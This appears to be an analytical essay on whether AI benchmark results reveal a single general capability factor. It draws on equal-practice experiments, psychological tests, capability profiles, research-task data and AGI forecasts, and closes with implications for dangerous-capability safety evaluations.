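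That experiment changed only the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions, might transfer better if it teaches general habits such as checking one's work, or worse if it teaches tricks that work only in the training environment. Burnham leaves open the possibility that reinforcement learning transfers very well.

A direct test would be to train identical copies of one model, each in a different domain, and then test every copy in all the domains. If training in mathematics raised mathematics scores by 20 points and coding scores by 10, half of the gain would have carried over to coding. Correlations between scores across commercial models can't show whether gains carry over, because developers train each model in many domains and rarely publish how much work went into each domain.

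### What happens when every model gets the same practice?

The equal-practice experiment in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, by Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Moritz Hardt, also shows how much uneven preparation makes benchmarks disagree about which models are best. The researchers used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. For each of the 1,464 combinations of model and benchmark, they trained the model for five passes through the practice data at each of three learning rates. They then gave the real test to the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

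They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Equal practice raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average for Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions whose ranking of models had disagreed with most of the others, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

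The first-component share rose from 70% to 86%. Uneven preparation therefore probably explains much of what had looked like separate abilities. Benchmarks from different subjects now correlated almost as strongly as those from the same subject. Question-answering benchmarks had an average tau of 0.83 with one another and 0.81 with tests of common sense.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and forum posts from 2025, which were too new for any of the models to have seen. Base models' rankings on this measure before the extra practice agreed well with their benchmark rankings afterwards (average tau 0.78), so a base model's skill at predicting ordinary text indicates how well it will do at many tasks once it has practised them. The agreement was weaker for models already trained to follow instructions (average tau 0.51).

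These results fit the deep world better than Burnham's second component does, but they don't establish it, because larger training runs could still be improving many separate abilities at once. The experiment also trained each model separately for each benchmark, so it doesn't show whether training for one helps with another. It included no frontier models or agent tasks. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks where the extra training had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, which may have made the agreement look somewhat stronger.

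Many newer benchmarks come without practice data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces this data with reinforcement learning at test time. The method made model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much more similar. But both benchmarks test mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about whether less similar abilities are connected.

### Giving models unfamiliar psychological tests

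Burnham suggests another way to tell the two worlds apart, which is to find a benchmark for something unusual and check whether it correlates with general capability. In the deep world it should correlate, even if no developer has worked on that task. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract the most attention, so the well-known unusual tests may be a biased sample.

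*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, comes close to this test. They found a single factor in ten standard benchmarks, with loadings from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. They then gave NeuroCognition, a set of adapted psychological tests, to ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

The set has three tests. In Raven's matrices, the model works out which pattern completes a three-by-three grid. In the spatial working memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens while trying not to reopen boxes already known to be empty. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it infers a sorting rule from feedback and has to detect when the rule changes.

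The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.97, but even 0.50 is a fairly strong correlation for tests so unlike ordinary benchmarks. This counts in favour of a general ability, although the tests are well known and descriptions of them probably appear in the models' training data.

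The picture version of Raven's matrices did not follow this pattern. Its correlation with the benchmark average was only 0.09, with an interval from about −0.57 to 0.68. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved 49% of the picture puzzles, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. People solve about 81%, and guessing would get 12.5% right.

The pattern in people is very different. Psychologists use matrix puzzles to measure fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge. Kovacs and Conway cite a review of 14 studies in which fluid reasoning correlated with the general factor at 0.93 or more. The picture puzzles may therefore be a good test of general ability in people but a poor one in these models.

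Part of the reason is that the models have trouble with images. On the harder spatial memory test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text describing the same situation. In process overlap theory's terms, vision may be a bottleneck that hides differences in reasoning. People were instead limited mainly by forgetting which boxes they had opened, and they scored 0.98 on average once they could see their past moves. The models always had this history but often failed to use it.

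Even the answer format could change which model scored higher. On the text version of the matrices, Grok 4 Fast scored 69% and GPT-5 scored 54% when both chose from eight answers, but GPT-5 led by 60.5% to 55.5% when they had to write their own.

### Is the factor intelligence or achievement?

In their study's subtitle, Ilić and Gignac ask whether the general factor in language models indicates artificial general intelligence or achievement. Achievement tests measure what someone has learned, while intelligence tests try to measure how well someone handles new problems. The factor alone can't settle the question. Pupils from better schools tend to do better in every subject, so a general factor would appear in exam results even if all pupils were equally good at solving new problems.

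Some of the difference between old and new models comes from practice. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, with Florian Dorner, studied practice on the type of task in a benchmark, which is legitimate, unlike training on the actual test questions. After they adjusted for this practice, old and new models followed the same scaling law, so the newer ones no longer had an advantage at the same scale. Models also began to do well on MMLU at a much smaller size than before the adjustment.

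But after equal practice, the rankings in the train-before-test experiment still mix what a model learned in pretraining with how well it learns something new. A model pretrained on more or better text starts the practice with more knowledge, so the remaining factor isn't a pure measure of intelligence.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that even IQ is better understood as an index of specific abilities than as a measure of one general ability. Similarly, a price index can rise because food, fuel and rent all became more expensive for separate reasons, and it still describes the cost of living usefully. If general capability scores work the same way, they can be useful for prediction without measuring any single thing inside the model. The NeuroCognition results suggest that such an index predicts average performance on unfamiliar tests well but can fail on a particular one.

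### What separates the leading models in late 2026?

The leading models still differ in ways that an overall score can hide. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems work out unfamiliar interactive environments. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. He also quoted a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the 9-point gap may reflect the surrounding software as much as the models. The gap is also small compared with the progress they share, since frontier models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

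Differences in guessing are much larger. The company Artificial Analysis uses its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it doesn't get right. In October and November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates may reflect what developers chose to reward more than what the models can do, since a model's tendency to guess need not depend on how much factual knowledge it has.

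A few contrasts like these can't show how strong the general factor is. With two models, any two tests on which their scores differ correlate at exactly 1 or −1. With four, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.70 to almost 1. The comparisons also use different Anthropic models, Fable 5.2 for ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 5.5 for guessing. In addition, writers tend to pick tests on which the leaders differ noticeably. Estimating the factor's strength would require scores for many strong models on the same broad set of tests, including tests where they hardly differ.

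## Does a strong general factor mean a system will be superhuman at everything?

The general factor reflects how much models that do better at one task also do better at others. Even a precise estimate of its strength would not show how any model compares with people. That requires the model's capability profile, which compares its level on each task with human levels. A model can have a very uneven profile even when the factor is strong, and one from a group with a weak factor can still outperform people at every task.

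### One factor and two human levels

Suppose a single quantity, g, determines every score exactly. Suppose also that models overtake the best people in mathematics at g = 1, but in research judgement (such as deciding which problems are worth working on) only at g = 4. The table shows how far each model is above or below the human level.

| g | Mathematics | Research judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −4 |
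| 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 | +2 | −1 |
| 4 | +3 | 0 |
| 5 | +4 | +1 |

The two abilities correlate at exactly 1, the first-component share is 100% and the effective dimensionality is 1. Yet the models at 2 and 3 are superhuman at mathematics and worse than people at research judgement. Factor analysis can't show how models compare with people, because it uses only the differences between models. If people became much better at research judgement, every correlation and eigenvalue would stay the same.

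The more tasks there are, the higher a model's g must be for it to beat people at all of them. Suppose the values of g at which models overtake people are normally distributed across tasks. A model with the average value beats people at half the tasks. To beat them at every task, it has to pass the highest value, which on average is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 tasks, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. So models could be superhuman at most tasks long before they are superhuman at all of them, even if one factor explains all the differences between models.

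Models can also be superhuman at every skill when the general factor is weak. In the earlier example of translation and chess, the four models from 2025 scored 65 or 75 on each skill, and the correlation between the two skills was 0. If people scored 50 on both, all four models would be superhuman at both.

A strong factor does support forecasts of progress. In the table, if a developer's mathematics score rises by 1, we can expect its research judgement score to rise by 1 too. The order is also the same for every developer, with mathematics first. But both forecasts assume that future models will differ from current ones the same way current models differ from each other. A new training method that improved only mathematics would break the relation, however high the correlation had been.

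If the factor weakened, the order of abilities relative to people would start to vary between models. If g has a standard deviation of 2 across models and the task-specific part of each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, mathematics and research judgement correlate at 0.94, and practically every model compares better with people in mathematics. If the task-specific part also has a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.5 and about one model in seven compares better in research judgement, so a single index is a poorer guide to what a particular model can do.

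### Measuring one system at a time

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, uses 18 scales of task demands to profile a model without comparing it with other models. Eleven of the scales are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about someone who doesn't know that her marble has been moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a scale depends on how its success rate changes as the demand rises.

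Suppose a task makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on four abilities. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, which should fail because its second ability is too low. A system with levels of 1, 5, 2 and 1 should succeed, but an overall score can't distinguish the two because their averages are the same.

In a study of 15 language models, different kinds of improvement changed different parts of the ability profile. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Training models to reason step by step improved quantitative and logical reasoning, learning and abstraction, and social abilities. A general factor could still explain most of the differences among those 15 models, but a developer who relied on step-by-step reasoning alone would get a different profile from one who relied on size. Calling any of these levels superhuman would also require measuring people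 on the same scales.

In a 2021 paper on a generality metric, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separated a system's capability from its generality. They plotted the system's success rate against task difficulty and defined capability as the area under the curve. Generality is high if the system succeeds at nearly every task up to a certain difficulty and fails at nearly every task beyond it. Suppose there are six levels of difficulty. One system solves every task on the lowest three levels and none above, while another solves half the tasks on all six. Both have a capability of 3, but the first is much more general.

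Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that an individual system can be highly capable without being general, because it can specialise. They also rarely found diminishing returns in generality among groups with high capability. This differs from a general factor staying strong, because their generality metric describes a single system and can be calculated without a population.

However, the result depends on how one measures difficulty. A common measure is the time a task takes a person, which the evaluation organisation METR uses for its time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems and found that human time is an uneven guide to what is hard for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as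 tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A system that fails some 2-minute tasks and solves some 30-minute ones looks uneven when difficulty is measured in human time, but the same results might look quite regular on a scale of difficulty for AI.

### A profile based on human abilities

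*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its abilities. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence with a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The AGI score ignores the general factor and adds up scores for ten of the broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

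| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Processing speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Every domain that changed between the two models improved, as one would expect if abilities rise together. But the gains varied widely. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7, while three of the ten domains didn't change. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories.

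Brett Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every domain the same weight. A system with 90% on processing speed and 0% on storing memories would get 9 points for its speed, but it's hard to call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything from one session to the next. A total of 57 could also come from scoring 5.7 points in each of ten domains, which would be a very different system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition more strictly, as requiring a system to match people across all the domains. On that reading, a high total can't make up for a zero, and the systems tested in 2025 were not AGI.

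It is also debatable whether human categories suit machines. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative when applied to AI, and left them out of their scales. GPT-5 scored 4 and 3 points in those two domains, but leaving them out would not make its profile more even, because its other eight scores still range from 0 to 10.

Even a score of 100% would not mean that a model is superhuman at everything, because the standard is a well-educated adult rather than the best expert, and each domain is capped at 10 points however far a model surpasses people. The ten domains also cover only digital work, while the fuller list of human abilities in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) includes smell, touch and physical coordination. That paper came out in November 2026 but used the 2025 AGI scores, so the table isn't a reliable description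 of current frontier models.

### Uneven results on real research tasks

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how its coding agents perform on tasks that its own researchers assign. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

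The gap is large for two kinds of technical work at the same company, but it doesn't show how the system compares with people, because nobody reported how often a skilled engineer would complete the same tasks without help. Serving code may be harder for everyone, in which case people would also succeed at it less often. Researchers might also hand over only the easy cases of one kind of task and the difficult cases of another.

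OpenAI also compared tasks by how long they would take a person:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both success rates rose by more than 20 percentage points, while the gap between them went from 10 points in March to 11 in October. This looks much like the example with two human levels, where abilities improve together without becoming equal. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so part of the rise may not come from better models.

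### Will AI match the best experts in every field by 2030?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. They argue that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use easily checked tasks, on which systems have improved quickly. Their own project, CRUX, gives agents long, messy tasks instead. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' first research papers.

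One plausible reason for such a gap is that reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A program can check a proof or run code, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

METR has also begun to test judgement, and published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But at evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

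So open-ended work is improving too. Whether the gap between it and easily checked tasks is growing is harder to tell, because that requires measuring both repeatedly on comparable scales. A rise from clearly below a bar to borderline above it can't be compared with a doubling of task length. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain hard to establish.

A widening gap between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks would not imply a weaker general factor either. If performance were 2g on checkable tasks and g on open-ended ones, where g is the general factor, the gap would widen as g rose, but the two would stay perfectly correlated.

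In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts that AI will be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He then expects automated research to compress so much progress into a single year that AI matches or exceeds the best human experts in every field by 2030.

This forecast doesn't require today's models to be equally capable at everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees with critics that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. The argument is that one ability, AI research, would speed up progress in all the others. Suppose g is now 1 and rises by 0.5 a year. Models would then need six years to reach g = 4, where they overtake people in research judgement. If they could automate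 AI research at g = 2 and progress became ten times faster, they would reach g = 4 in about two years and five months from now.

But if automating AI research requires research judgement, the acceleration can't start until g = 4, and the six years remain. Much of Patel's disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues therefore depends on how much of AI research consists of checkable tasks. OpenAI's results and METR's tests of judgement provide direct evidence on this, but correlations between benchmarks don't.

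Forecasters who expect rapid progress also disagree about how soon AI will gain the last abilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

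### What this means for safety testing

Developers and governments want to know whether a new model has particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testing for these directly takes time and expertise, so inferring them from a general index would be convenient.

Suppose an ability becomes dangerous when its score passes the level expected at g = 4, and a new model has g = 3. If the part of the score specific to that ability has a standard deviation of 0.5, there is a 2% chance that the model is already past that level. If the standard deviation is 2, the chance is 31%. Even with a standard deviation of 0.5, there is a 37% chance that at least one of twenty such models is past that level, assuming the ability-specific parts of their scores are independent.

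Evaluators can therefore use a general index in place of a direct test when they have found, across many models, that the dangerous ability closely follows the index, and when the new model's predicted ability is below the dangerous level by much more than the usual prediction error. The new model should also resemble the ones they tested, in both its training and the tools it can use. A small general-purpose model well behind last year's best would often meet these conditions, so evaluators could save their direct tests for stronger models.

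The index can't replace a direct test when a model is near the dangerous level or beyond the range of models that evaluators have tested. It is also unreliable for a model with special training. A developer could train a mid-ranking model on biology data and greatly improve its biology ability without much effect on its average over 30 benchmarks. The index would then underestimate that ability by far more than its past errors would lead evaluators to expect. A high index is still a good reason to test early, but a modest one doesn't show that a specially trained model is safe.

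An index can mislead even about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares task lengths inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted, so a constant correction would not fix the error.

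Some of that difference may come from the data. Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth were, no system could reach 80% success overall. In this example, the index overestimated what the models could do in practice. Underestimating a dangerous ability would be worse, because evaluators might skip a test they needed.

A demand profile might be a useful intermediate step. Evaluators could rate a dangerous task on the 18 scales and compare the ratings with a model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that predictions based on demand levels were more accurate than predictions from models trained on the text of the questions, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. But their benchmarks consisted of ordinary questions, so evaluators would need to check the predictions against direct tests of dangerous tasks before relying on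 them.

A system with uneven abilities can still do serious harm. A model that finds software flaws better than any person could be dangerous even if it can't remember yesterday's conversation. People who see it fail at an easy puzzle may also wrongly assume that it is bad at hacking.

A model's weaknesses protect against some dangers. If a harmful project has four steps, and a model completes each of the first three 98% of the time but the last only 10% of the time, it succeeds in about 9% of attempts. But a person, a piece of software or another model might do the last step instead. If that raises the step's success rate to 90%, the project succeeds about 85% of the time. The model's weak ability may also improve quickly, as the rise in the AGI reasoning score from 0 to 7 in two years suggests. Evaluators who rely on a weakness would have to retest that ability with each new model, and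 also test what the model can do with help on the weak step.
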